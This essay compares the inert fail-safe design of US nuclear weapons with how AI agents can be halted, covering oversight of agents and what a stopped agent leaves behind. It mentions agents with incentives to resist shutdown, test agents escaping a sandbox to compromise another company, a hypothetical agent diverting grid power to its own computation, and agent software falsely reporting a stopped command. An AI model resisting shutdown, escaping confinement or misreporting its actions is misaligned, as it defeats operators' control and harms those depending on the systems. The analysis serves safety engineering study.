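# Inert Fail-Safe States in Nuclear Weapons and the Search for a Safe Default in Deployed AI Agents

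## Safe states, nuclear weapons and AI agents

A safe state is a condition in which a machine causes no unacceptable harm, and engineers who build dangerous machines try to ensure that accidents end in one. Modern US nuclear weapons have an unusually strong safe state. Each weapon contains a part that it needs to detonate, and this part breaks early in a severe accident such as a fire, leaving the weapon permanently unable to produce a nuclear explosion. AI agents are newer machines, programs that use a language model to choose actions and then carry them out, in some cases inside businesses and public services that people depend on. It is much less clear what state an agent ends up in when something goes wrong, or whether that state is safe.

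*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), an introductory paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the accident that weapon designers worry about. A transport vehicle crashes, its fuel burns, and a downed power line feeds stray electricity into the warhead. Switches keep that electricity away from the firing circuit, but they will fail if the fire lasts long enough. Well before then, the heat destroys another component, the weak link, without which the weapon cannot fire. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the switches to a steel combination lock in the same fire, where the ice cream melts long before the lock softens.

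Suppose a water utility has an AI agent reroute supply around a main that needs repair. The agent has closed the valves on the old route and started two of the three pumping stations on the new one when an operator notices something odd in the agent's log and cuts off its access. The agent stops at once, but the valves stay closed, the third station stays idle, and an order it placed an hour earlier for water tankers still goes through that evening. Pressure falls in part of the town until somebody works out which steps the agent had taken and which remained.

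### Terms for how systems fail

Engineers have a vocabulary for these differences, and household machines illustrate most of it.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | A condition that a system can enter, on command or through a failure, in which it causes no unacceptable harm | A car parked on level ground with its engine off |
| Inert state | A safe state in which the system can no longer perform its dangerous function at all | A hair dryer whose one-use thermal fuse has melted, so that it will not heat again |
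| Safe default | The safe state that a system reaches by itself when it loses power, signals or instructions | A lawnmower with its blade at rest because the user let go of the lever |
| Fail-safe | Designed so that a failure leads to a safe state | Truck brakes that air pressure holds off, so that a serious leak applies them |
| Fail-operational | Designed to keep working after a failure, because stopping would be dangerous | An airliner that flies on after losing an engine |
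| Graceful degradation | Loss of function in planned steps, with the most important functions kept longest | A phone on a low battery that dims its screen and stops background updates but still makes calls |

The parked car is safe but not inert, since anyone with the key can drive it away. A device can also be inert in one function but not in others. Once a nuclear weapon's weak link has failed, the weapon cannot produce a nuclear explosion, which US standards define as an energy release greater than that of four pounds of TNT. It can still burn, and its conventional high explosive can still go off and scatter plutonium. Bombs of an older design scattered plutonium this way near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, after a bomber collided with its refueling tanker, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

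Some machines are dangerous to switch off abruptly. Perez (2026) gives the example of a chemical plant in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has dealt with halting dangerous systems. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt may release them at once. Designers therefore install sensors, control logic and shutdown valves that stop the process in a fixed order, and they commonly set these up so that a loss of power or signal starts the same sequence. The plant has a safe default because people worked out what it should be and built it. An airliner at cruising altitude has no safe default until it lands, so its designers make it fail-operational.

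### The always/never requirement

Governments require nuclear weapons to be reliable as well as safe. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official US Department of Defense handbook, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". Scott Sagan wrote that it required the military commands "to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced on the web page *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

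No test can prove that a weapon will never detonate prematurely, so the standard sets limits on the probability. In normal environments, which are the expected conditions of storage, transport and operation, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal environments, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike or a shipboard fire, it may not exceed one in a million per accident. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that enable it. They come from a 1968 letter by Carl Walske, a defense official. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that before the letter, some agencies had assumed an accident and asked what would follow, as Walske's second limit does, while others had counted the unlikelihood of the accident itself as part of the safety margin.

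The two halves conflict because they depend on the same chain of parts. A firing signal gets through only if every switch in the chain works, but a single switch can block a stray signal. Wolfgang describes two independent safety devices in series, each with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly letting a signal pass. Together, they reduce that chance to at most one in a million. But if, for illustration, each device also had a 1% chance of sticking when the crew wanted it to operate, a weapon with one device would fail on 1% of authorized attempts and a weapon with two on about 2%. In Weaver's terms, any feature that prevents accidental use can also "dud" the weapon during authorized use. The Army objected for this reason when Sandia's engineers proposed motion and pressure sensors for missile warheads in the late 1950s. Through the 1970s and 1980s, the engineers routinely needed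 years, and sometimes decades, to win military approval and funding for changes they thought urgent.

Making a nuclear weapon easier to ready can also make it less safe. Early US bombs had a removable nuclear core, which crews kept apart from the bomb and inserted during flight. Without its core, a bomb was about as inert as a bomb can be, but it was awkward to make ready, and nobody could insert a core into a missile warhead in flight. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, which improved readiness but removed the protection of storing the core separately. In January 1961, a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two sealed bombs. Weaver reports that the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and that a single low-voltage switch prevented it from detonating.

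Weak links ease the conflict between the two demands because the "always" demand applies only in normal environments. Wolfgang notes that the military no longer requires a weapon to work once it has been through a crash or a fire, so the designer can let it destroy its own ability to detonate. This arrangement depends on people having no need for a bomb that has just been in a plane crash. The Department of Defense similarly distinguishes reliability, which concerns what must work, from safety, which concerns how things fail, and it requires weapon safety to hold with or without human intervention.

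### What an AI agent is

A language model takes in text and puts out text. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request. A separate program with access to the email account reads the request, sends the message using a password or digital key, and returns the result to the model as text, from which the model produces its next request. An AI agent is a model combined with a program that carries out the model's outputs as actions through tools and accounts. In practice, several programs often share this work, with one running this loop and others connecting it to outside services.

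Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on agents that accompanies the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, regard this ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models. A chatbot's error misinforms a reader, who may not act on it, but an agent's error can change a record or move money before anyone has read it. In a simulated test in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), an agent that handled building permits wrote a few lines of text that called a tool, and the tool moved a permit to final closeout while a fire-safety reinspection was still pending.

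The distinction matters for stopping an agent because there are two places to intervene. One can try to build or train a model whose outputs never interfere with a stop, or remove the program's ability to carry out those outputs.

Research on the first of these centers on the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful AI agent that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown. An agent that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot advance the goal once it is off. Penalizing resistance or rewarding compliance can produce an agent that shuts itself down, which makes it useless. An agent that does nothing is not a solution either, because it is not useful. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved theorems, which Perez summarizes, on how hard it is to design an agent that meets all these conditions. The shutdown problem concerns whether an agent will let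 people turn it off, not what happens to the water supply afterwards. An agent that complies perfectly with a stop can still leave the valves closed.

### The claim and the simplest reply

The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation, although Wolfgang counts 32 accidents with its nuclear weapons, several of which set off the high explosive. This record could be a reason for optimism about AI agents, because careful engineering has for decades controlled a technology that could kill millions by mistake, and it may do the same for them.

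One objection to using the nuclear safety record as evidence about AI is that weapon safety relies on an inert state. A weapon in trouble can permanently lose its dangerous function without anyone suffering from the loss. An agent is embedded when other people's work or supplies depend on what it does from hour to hour. Such an agent has no inert state, because its dangerous function is also its useful one. If that is right, the nuclear safety record can be accurate and still be weaker evidence than it looks that people can manage AI.

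The history complicates the first premise. Most of the accidents that Wolfgang and Weaver describe happened before Sandia developed weak links in the early 1970s. In many of the earliest, the weapon was inert because its core was outside the bomb. Designers later sealed the core inside, but for some years they had not yet added anything that failed early. The Goldsboro accident happened in that period, and it was partly luck that no weapon detonated in those years. This makes the overall record less impressive, but it supports the view that an inert state is very valuable, since the safety margin was thinnest when weapons lacked one. The objection also does not show that embedded agents are unmanageable. Airliners have no inert state in mid-air either, and people have learned to run them safely by other means.

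The obvious reply is that software can be switched off, and Perez gives the best reason for believing it. The program that turns a model's text into action is conventional software, so an operator can stop it by revoking its credential, closing its account, or cutting its connection. These measures work whatever the model produces, so even a model that resists shutdown in its output accomplishes nothing once the program stops acting on that output. Large-scale stops have happened too. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it had restored access worldwide by July 1. Software also has an advantage over the bomb, because a weapon with a burnt-out weak link is scrap, while an operator who stops an agent by mistake can start it again.

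This reply is sufficient for many agents. If someone had halted the permit agent one step earlier, the permit would have stayed pending, which was the correct outcome. The reply also holds for the program itself, as long as someone can reach all of its credentials. Perez doubts that someone always can, because developers, deployers and infrastructure operators may each control only part of the system.

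But a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, as Perez observes. These are the agent's pending effects, along with unanswered messages, open orders and half-finished changes. The tanker order in the water utility was one of them. Bengio and colleagues accordingly define interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. They assign the job of reverting its effects, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment where it runs.

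Stopping an agent may also leave a physical process uncontrolled, or fail to restore one the agent has already wrecked. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates a country's electricity diverts power to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Operators halt the agent, but the plants' capacity returns only over days, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. The scenario is invented, but this kind of dependence on desalination is real. In early September 2026, a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

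## How a weak link makes a nuclear weapon inert

A weak link has to break early in a fire but otherwise work reliably throughout the weapon's life, which can be 30 years or more. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, turned to weak links in the early 1970s, after accidents and tests had shown that the switches and wiring they relied on for safety could fail dangerously.

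### The accidents behind the design

The bombs that fell at Goldsboro in 1961 each had a ready/safe switch, which interrupted the lines carrying the firing signal. One of these switches prevented a detonation. Weaver explains that many ready/safe switches had small motors that ran on a 28-volt signal from the aircraft. The signal was supposed to come only when the crew armed the bomb, but in a crash a loose or shorted wire could supply the same voltage, turn the switch and then energize the firing circuit behind it. A crew member could also turn the switch by bumping the control or playing with it out of boredom. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 25 ready/safe switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error.

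Goldsboro also showed that an accident can closely resemble an attack. One bomb's parachute opened and lowered it to the ground, much as it would have over a target. Some of the bomb's other safety devices responded to acceleration or air pressure, which are nearly the same whether a crew releases a bomb or the aircraft breaks up around it.

In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana, pushed partly by the jet blast of the aircraft ahead. Its landing gear hit a concrete electrical manhole box, and the aircraft caught fire, burning parts of all five weapons. Wolfgang points out that the weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, which their designers had not anticipated. Engineers concluded from this that they needed a safety method that did not depend on listing every possible accident.

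Two more accidents spread plutonium over a wide area. At Palomares in 1966, the high explosive in two of a bomber's four weapons went off when they hit the ground. In January 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and fire destroyed its four weapons. Cleanup crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. The day after the Thule crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

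Until then, analysts had calculated the risk of an accidental detonation by assuming, for example, that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, write that some of these assumptions had no technical basis, even when they were used in sophisticated computer models. Sandia's engineers burned and crushed the actual parts and found that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, circuit boards melted and shorted to new places, and impacts forced switches closed. They filled a room with burned circuit boards to show to managers and visiting defense officials. Plummer and Greenwood argue that the basic mistake was expecting an accident to make a safety device out of charred insulation and melted solder. A weak link also relies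 on heat to break a circuit, but engineers choose the material and know the temperature at which it melts.

### The Walske criteria

Earlier studies of how safe a weapon should be gave very different answers. Weaver describes one Defense Department study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. A second study put the chance of an accidental explosion at one in 10 million over the lifetime of a weapon in storage. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, it estimated a one-in-five chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion every decade and treated an atomic bomb explosion as certain.

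Carl Walske's 1968 letter replaced these figures with limits of one in a billion per weapon lifetime and one in a million per accident. At the per-accident limit, 32 accidents involving one compliant weapon each would together carry about a one-in-31,000 chance of a nuclear detonation.

Walske also required every weapon to be "one-point safe", which means that if the high explosive starts to detonate at a single point, as it might when a bomb hits the ground, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million. This requirement covers accidents that switches and weak links cannot prevent, because the explosive goes off without a firing signal.

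*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) gives looser limits of one in 1,000 for a bomb and one in 10,000 for a missile warhead. These apply from the time the weapon receives its first enabling signal until it arms itself close to the target.

### Isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence

Sandia's engineers based their new approach on three principles, plus a fourth that made the numerical safety requirements achievable. The first is isolation, keeping energy away from the parts that could start a nuclear detonation. A metal barrier encloses these parts and blocks electricity from outside. Plummer and Greenwood note that a perfect barrier would make a weapon perfectly safe but also impossible to fire. The barrier therefore needs openings, and strong links keep them locked until someone deliberately unlocks them.

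Incompatibility means that the signal for opening a strong link should not resemble anything an accident might produce. Wolfgang's example of a bad choice is 440-volt, three-phase power, because commercial power lines carry it. A strong link instead responds to a pattern, often of 24 steps with two possibilities at each, which allows about 17 million patterns. Stray current is not random, however, so engineers also check that the chosen pattern does not resemble signals that occur naturally or in accidents. Most strong links lock after a single wrong step, and further signals can neither open nor reset them. The weapon does not store the pattern, so an internal fault cannot replay it.

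Strong links are mechanical because engineers can predict how mechanical parts behave in an accident. Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* describes two in the W76-1, a submarine-launched warhead. Each opens a shutter, one electrical and the other magnetic. Energy from the battery can reach the capacitor, which stores the charge for the detonators, only after both shutters open. Workers assemble the electrical strong link by hand from 250 pieces.

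The weak link, often the capacitor itself, provides the third principle, inoperability. Designers build it from materials with a low melting point, so that in a fuel fire it loses the ability to store a charge while the strong links still work. Weaver says that a weapon of this design typically has at least one weak link that responds to heat, and that designers are encouraged to add others that respond to impact or crushing.

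A weak link needs no sensor, battery or command. Brewer contrasts passive safety features, such as a physical barrier, with active ones, such as an air bag, which must be triggered. Unlike a barrier, a weak link has to change state, but the same heat that threatens the strong links causes that change and disables the weapon. The inert state is therefore a safe default that the weapon reaches even if the accident has destroyed every wire leading to it.

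Donnell combines these principles in a definition of "assured safety", which requires harmful energy to stay away from the critical parts of a working weapon until the weapon becomes irreversibly inoperable. He sets the same aim for other high-consequence systems, including electrical grids. The fourth principle, independence, requires the layers of protection to fail for separate reasons, and the one-in-a-million figure depends on it.

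### A downed power line, then a fire

Wolfgang describes a simplified warhead that does not represent any real design. For a firing signal to have any effect, it must pass an ordinary internal safety switch and then two strong links, and the weak link must be intact. In storage, the safety switch and the two strong links each have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly letting a signal through. If they fail independently, the chance that all three do so is at most one in a billion, which meets Walske's limit for normal environments.

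In the first accident, a transport vehicle crashes and a power line falls on the warhead. Wolfgang assumes that the crash has damaged the internal switch, so stray current gets past it and reaches the strong links. The strong links still work, and the current lacks the pattern that would open them. Together they keep the chance of a detonation at or below one in a million. The weak link is undamaged and contributes nothing. The weapon is in a safe state but not inert, because the correct signals could still fire it.

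In the second accident, the vehicle's fuel also burns, and the heat disables the weak link while the strong links still block the current. If the fire continues, the strong links eventually weaken too. Wolfgang writes that the protection from each strong link then drops from one in a thousand to an unknown, lower level. Current may pass through both of them, but the circuit behind them can no longer set off the nuclear explosive.

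Donnell illustrates the sequence with a capacitor that fails at 300°F (about 150°C) and a strong link that fails at 1100°F (about 590°C). If both parts heat up together, the weapon passes through three stages.

| Temperature of both parts | Strong link | Weak link | What prevents a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300°F | Working | Working | The strong link blocks stray signals |
| 300°F to 1100°F | Working | Failed | Either one would be enough |
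| Above 1100°F | Failed | Failed | The weapon can no longer fire |

The middle stage is the safety margin. The dangerous combination, a failed strong link and a working weak link, does not appear in the table because both parts are at the same temperature at each stage, but a real fire can heat one side of a weapon much faster than the other.

### The chance that the links fail in the wrong order

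Designers therefore need to know which part fails first in time, as well as which fails at the lower temperature. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, analyze the problem as a race between the links. Several strong links in a row each block the signal, so all of them have to fail before it can pass. If the failure of any one weak link disables the weapon, only the earliest weak-link failure matters. The risk is then:

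**P(latest strong-link failure time < earliest weak-link failure time)**

Take one strong link and one weak link whose failure times are independent. Let s(t) be the probability density of the strong link failing at time t, and W(t) the probability that the weak link has failed by then. The risk is:

**∫ s(t) × [1 − W(t)] dt**

The formula multiplies the chance that the strong link fails at each moment by the chance that the weak link is still working then, and adds up the products over the whole fire. With two strong links, A and B, either may fail last, so s(t) becomes a(t)B(t) + b(t)A(t), where the lowercase letters are failure densities and the capitals are the chances that each link has already failed.

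Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure*, extend the formula to any number of links, and to designs in which a single strong-link failure is enough to lose safety. They check their computer calculations by giving every link the same distribution of failure times, which makes every order of failure equally likely. With two strong links and one weak link, the weak link then fails last in one case out of three. A weak link is therefore of little use unless it reliably fails much earlier than the strong links.

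A worked example from the 2004 report shows how uneven heating affects the risk that the strong link fails first. Both links start at 100°C. The weak link heats by 2°C a minute and the strong link by 2.1°C. The weak link is equally likely to fail at any temperature between 200°C and 600°C, and the strong link at any temperature between 500°C and 1,000°C. The strong link fails first in 3.7% of cases. If both heated at the same rate, the figure would be 2.5%, so a 5% difference in heating rate raises the risk by about half.

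These percentages are the chances of losing what Helton and colleagues call "assured" safety, not the chances of a nuclear detonation. If the strong links fail first, the weapon is no longer guaranteed to be safe, but it will not fire unless suitable energy also reaches the right parts before the weak link fails. The chance of a detonation is therefore smaller, but their calculation does not estimate how much smaller.

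This invented example comes closer to Walske's limit. Suppose that in a fire the weak link fails after 5 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the strong link after 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, the gap between them is also normally distributed, with an average of 15 minutes and a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16 minutes. The strong link fails first only if the gap is below zero, which is 4.74 standard deviations from the average and has a probability of about one in a million. If uneven heating cuts the average gap to 5 minutes, zero is only 1.58 standard deviations away, and the probability rises to about 6%.

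| Assumptions | Chance that every strong link fails before the weak link |
|---|---|
| Average gap of 15 minutes | About 1 in a million |
| Average gap of 10 minutes | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Average gap of 5 minutes | About 6% |
| Average gap of 5 minutes, plus a second, independent strong link | About 0.5% |
| Average gap of 15 minutes, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two failure times | About 7 in a billion |
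| Average gap of 15 minutes, with no part more than three standard deviations early or late | Zero |

A second strong link reduces the 6% to about 0.5%. This is higher than the roughly 0.3% given by squaring 6%, because both strong links are paired with the same weak link. If that weak link lasts unusually long, both strong links have more time to fail before it.

Correlation between the weak link and the strong link is useful because if a hotter fire speeds up both failures, the gap between them varies less. This is a reason to put the parts side by side, which Plummer and Greenwood describe as the ideal. In the first generation of strong links, the capacitor that served as the weak link was sometimes too far away, and a local hot spot could damage the strong link before the capacitor had failed permanently. In one later design, the weak link was a small explosive pellet inside the strong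 link. The mechanism held the pellet out of line with the detonator until it received the right signal. With both links in one device, a hot spot was much less likely to reach one without the other.

The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt the first. In the original example, the links are most likely to fail in the wrong order by both failing at about 6.5 minutes. For the strong link, that is 4.5 standard deviations earlier than average, and the normal distribution predicts that about one strong link in 300,000 would fail that early. Nobody has tested enough strong links to know whether the distribution is accurate so far from the average. If manufacturing rules out such extreme parts, the risk is zero, but if a rare defect makes them more common, the risk could be far above one in a million. Helton and colleagues caution against using normal distributions without cutting off their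 tails, and report that they have seen uncut tails cause serious errors in analyses that supported important decisions.

The fire is also uncertain, in addition to this variation between parts. In 2004, Helton and colleagues repeated a calculation for 200 combinations of uncertain inputs and obtained a range of risks instead of a single value. *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/ Strong Link Systems*, by Brooks, Darby and Helton, also calculates "belief" and "plausibility", which act as lower and upper bounds on a probability when there is too little evidence to fix it exactly. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure* (Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, 2022) allows for a delay between when a link starts to degrade and when it fails, during which a partly melted weak link still works and so provides no protection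 yet.

### Why testing cannot show one in a million

Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that a safety subsystem meets a limit of one failure in a thousand, and only for one set of conditions. A part that just meets the limit has about an even chance of passing 700 tests in a row, because 0.999 to the power of 700 is about one half. Engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure for 95% confidence.

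For a single part with a limit of one in a million, the same calculation gives about 700,000 tests for 50% confidence and 3 million for 95%. Wolfgang notes that this much testing would use up far more parts than anyone would ever make for the weapons. Many of the tests would also destroy the part. Donnell adds that no number of destructive tests would be enough, because the possible accidents are too varied.

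Designers therefore combine two subsystems, each with a limit of one in a thousand. About 1,400 tests, 700 for each, can then replace 700,000. But multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails given that the first has. Suppose that, one time in ten, whatever defeats the first subsystem also defeats the second. The combined risk is then one in 10,000, a hundred times Walske's limit. Testing the subsystems separately cannot reveal this dependence, and testing them together would again take hundreds of thousands of trials.

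An accident can easily create this kind of connection. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, gives the example of a single lightning strike that shorts one part, melts another, ignites a third and moves a fourth into an unsafe position. He concedes that where data are sparse, calling two failures independent is a matter of judgment. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, warns that people tend to overestimate the independence of backup measures, and that an inspector who trusts a colleague's work may check it less carefully.

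Engineers try to justify the assumption by making the subsystems as different as they can. They use different materials, mechanisms and types of energy, place the parts away from each other, and sometimes assign them to separate design teams. The two strong links can be far apart and still be close to a weak link if each has its own. Plummer and Greenwood consider it desirable to give each strong link its own weak link, but say that designers have not always managed this because space is limited and acceptable weak links are hard to find. If two strong links depend on the same capacitor and it melts too late, both lose its protection.

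Aging can also cause related failures. Darby (2011), in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation*, observes that the accepted limits assume independent failures, but that the same kind of deterioration could affect many old weapons at once.

Brewer acknowledges in his 2018 account that engineers "assert" that a weapon meets the limits, based on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. The physics is the strongest part of the case, because a material's melting point is predictable and a laboratory can measure it on small samples. Since 1968, Sandia has also had a separate department, with its own funding and management, to challenge the designers' claims.

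Real accidents have provided little evidence about how well the new safety design works. The most recent one that Weaver describes took place in 1980, and by 1990 only half of the US stockpile had the design. Specialists still seem fairly confident in it. Weaver reports that participants in a 2012 workshop on weapon safety and security were generally not very concerned about the safety of existing warheads, and worried more about cost, command and control, and security.

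### What an inert weapon can still do

Weak links would not have prevented the contamination at Palomares or Thule, because they do not keep the conventional explosive from going off. Designers can reduce this danger by using insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. Weaver lists these among the improvements that future weapons may receive, but warns that major changes are hard to fund.

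Even the protection against a nuclear detonation depends on how energy gets in. Brewer writes that energy can come through the weapon's own firing components, reach the detonators from another source, or set off the high explosive directly. A melted capacitor blocks only the first route. Current from elsewhere might still enter the cables that run to the detonators, so Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed a strong link at the detonator itself. Electrical links are irrelevant to the third route, where safety depends on the one-point requirement. Donnell wrote in 2011 that designers had to evaluate whether an accident could set off the explosive at several points at once, but that no design requirements for this existed yet.

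A weak link can also fail when it should not. A lower melting point gives it a wider margin to fail before the strong links in a fire, but also brings it closer to the temperatures the weapon meets in storage and flight. If it fails at those temperatures, the weapon becomes a dud without having had an accident. The one-attempt rule for strong links carries a similar risk, because an error in a genuine signal locks the mechanism just as a stray signal does. Unlike a dud after a fire, a dud without an accident violates the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Marcus Craig, a Sandia manager, told Sandia Lab News that adversaries would plan differently if they thought there was any chance of a US weapon not working.

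## When being switched off is safe, and whether an AI agent qualifies

A capacitor that melts in a fire can act as a weak link that makes a warhead safe, but a pacemaker that lost a vital part in the same way could kill its wearer. The weapon's inert state is safe partly because of the weak link and partly because of how people use weapons. Its safety depends on six conditions, which can also be used to test whether other machines are safe when switched off.

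### What makes the weapon's inert state safe

Two of the conditions determine whether being off is safe at all. Nobody needs a nuclear weapon to work during an accident, so disabling it deprives nobody of anything. A nuclear explosion can happen only if certain parts of the weapon still work, so disabling those parts prevents one. A hydroelectric dam meets neither condition. People need its electricity, and the water behind it can flood a valley whether or not the turbines are running.

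The other four determine whether the weapon reaches its inert state and stays there. The heat of a fire melts the weak link, so nobody has to notice the danger or decide what to do. The damage is permanent, and engineers can check in advance at what temperature it will happen. Everything that could cause the explosion is inside one casing, so nothing elsewhere needs to be disabled. The weapon cannot anticipate the loss of its weak link or act to prevent it.

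In *Engineered Safety* (2015), a presentation on safety in its own workplaces, Sandia National Laboratories tells staff to treat a system as unsafe until somebody has shown that it is safe. Without this "positive verification", staff cannot tell whether they have avoided an accident because the safeguards work or because they have been lucky.

### Three agents against the same conditions

Three AI agents serve as examples. The first writes and tests code in a sandbox, a computing environment with no access to outside systems. The second trades securities or orders supplies for a firm. The third balances a power grid by adjusting generator output to match demand.

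| Condition | Nuclear weapon | Coding agent in a sandbox | Trading or ordering agent | Grid-balancing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs it to work during an accident | Yes | Yes, the work is merely late | Sometimes | No |
| The harm requires it to work | Yes, for a nuclear explosion | Yes | Only for new orders | No, its absence can cause a blackout |
| The accident itself turns it off | Yes, in a fire | Only if power or computing fails | Only if power or computing fails | Only if power or computing fails |
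| Being off is permanent and easy to check | Yes | Yes, if the operator deletes the sandbox | No | No, and it has to be able to restart |
| Everything that matters is in one place | Yes | Yes, if the sandbox holds | No, brokers and suppliers hold its orders | No, the grid covers a whole region |
| It cannot anticipate the stop | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The coding agent comes closest to the weapon in being safe when switched off. If its operator stops it halfway through an edit, the half-changed files stay in the sandbox, which the operator can delete. This works only if the agent has stayed inside the sandbox. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, OpenAI agents being tested broke out of theirs and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

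Whether it is safe to switch off the trading agent can depend on exactly when it happens. Suppose the agent buys $10 million of oil and is about to sell futures contracts to protect the firm against a fall in the price. Stopping it before it buys the oil or after it sells the futures is safe. If somebody stops it in between, the firm owns unprotected oil and loses $500,000 if the price falls 5%.

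Letting the agent finish can be worse than stopping it. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. An immediate halt is clearly right, even though it does not undo the completed trades, because reversing them is slow and expensive and may not fully restore the portfolio. An operator who has just noticed something strange may not know whether stopping the agent or letting it finish would do more harm.

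The grid agent fails both of the conditions that make being off safe. People still need electricity in an emergency, and the agent's absence can cause a blackout. The blackout would not be immediate, because generators adjust automatically to small imbalances, and if a shortage becomes serious, relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. But these protections are part of the grid, not the agent, so the safety of stopping the agent depends on how well they work.

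Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, count shutting down critical infrastructure and using military force among the decisions that are very hard to reverse. They would deny AI systems any direct control of energy systems. Under that rule, an agent could advise the grid's operators but not replace them, and switching the agent off would be much less dangerous.

All three agents differ from the weapon in how they get shut down. The fire that endangers a weapon also melts its weak link and so disables the weapon. An agent's accident may simply be a bad decision, which has no physical effect that would shut the agent down, so a person or a monitoring program has to notice the mistake. An operator can set a time limit instead, but that stops sound agents along with faulty ones, and a faulty agent can do a lot of harm before the time runs out.

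### The case that every agent has a safe default

There is nevertheless a strong argument that AI agents already have the inert state that weapon designers had to invent. A model at rest is a file of numbers on a disk. It produces nothing until a processor runs it, and its output changes nothing until a separate program acts on it. An agent therefore needs electricity, computing capacity and valid credentials the whole time it works, and if it loses any one of them it soon stops doing anything new. A warhead needs a weak link to make it inert because it carries its own explosive and nuclear material, which remain dangerous for decades in a locked bunker with no outside supply.

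Some engineers want to make this dependence stricter. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorization. These chips would reverse the current default, in which an AI system runs until somebody halts it. Perez adds that their value depends on who decides whether to renew and what evidence they use. A faulty agent will keep running if renewal is a formality, but if renewal requires a careful inspection, a late inspection could shut down a sound agent that a hospital relies on.

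The argument is right about new actions, because an agent without power cannot place another order, however capable it is and whatever it would prefer. Stopping an agent also often does little harm, which is a good reason to stop it first and investigate afterwards. For the coding agent in its sandbox, these points are enough to show that being switched off is safe.

Switching off an AI agent may make the agent inert while its pending effects and the process it was controlling remain active. A stopped trading agent may have left orders with five brokers that could still be filled, whereas a warhead disabled by a melted capacitor has no explosion in progress elsewhere.

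Some of these effects are hard to find. According to *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which is about testing AI systems, an agent's saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings can affect other programs after its run has ended. Stopping the agent could even trigger further activity, because many computer services have a program that watches for crashes and restarts whatever has stopped. To shut an agent down properly, the evaluator therefore has to find related work, cancel pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access, then check that nothing remains that could continue or restart. The evaluator can do this only for activity they still control.

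An operator also cannot always trust the agent's software when it reports a stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the programs that run agents, interrupted a 30-second command in three trials. The program immediately reported that it had aborted the command before completion, but the command kept running and took effect in all three. Such a report does not meet Sandia's standard of positive verification.

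Pausing and resuming an agent can also cause problems. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes tests of several software frameworks for building agents. In every framework that could run tasks in parallel and hold an action for approval, other tasks kept acting while one waited for a person's decision. In one design, resuming the agent made it repeat actions it had already completed. If the water utility's agent in the opening example had worked this way, pausing it after it had ordered tankers and then resuming it could have resulted in a second order.

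Developers can fix defects like these, so they are weak evidence that agents cannot have a safe state. Payments that a bank has settled are a harder problem, because changing the agent's software will not reverse them.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. Different companies usually control them, and something survives a halt at each.

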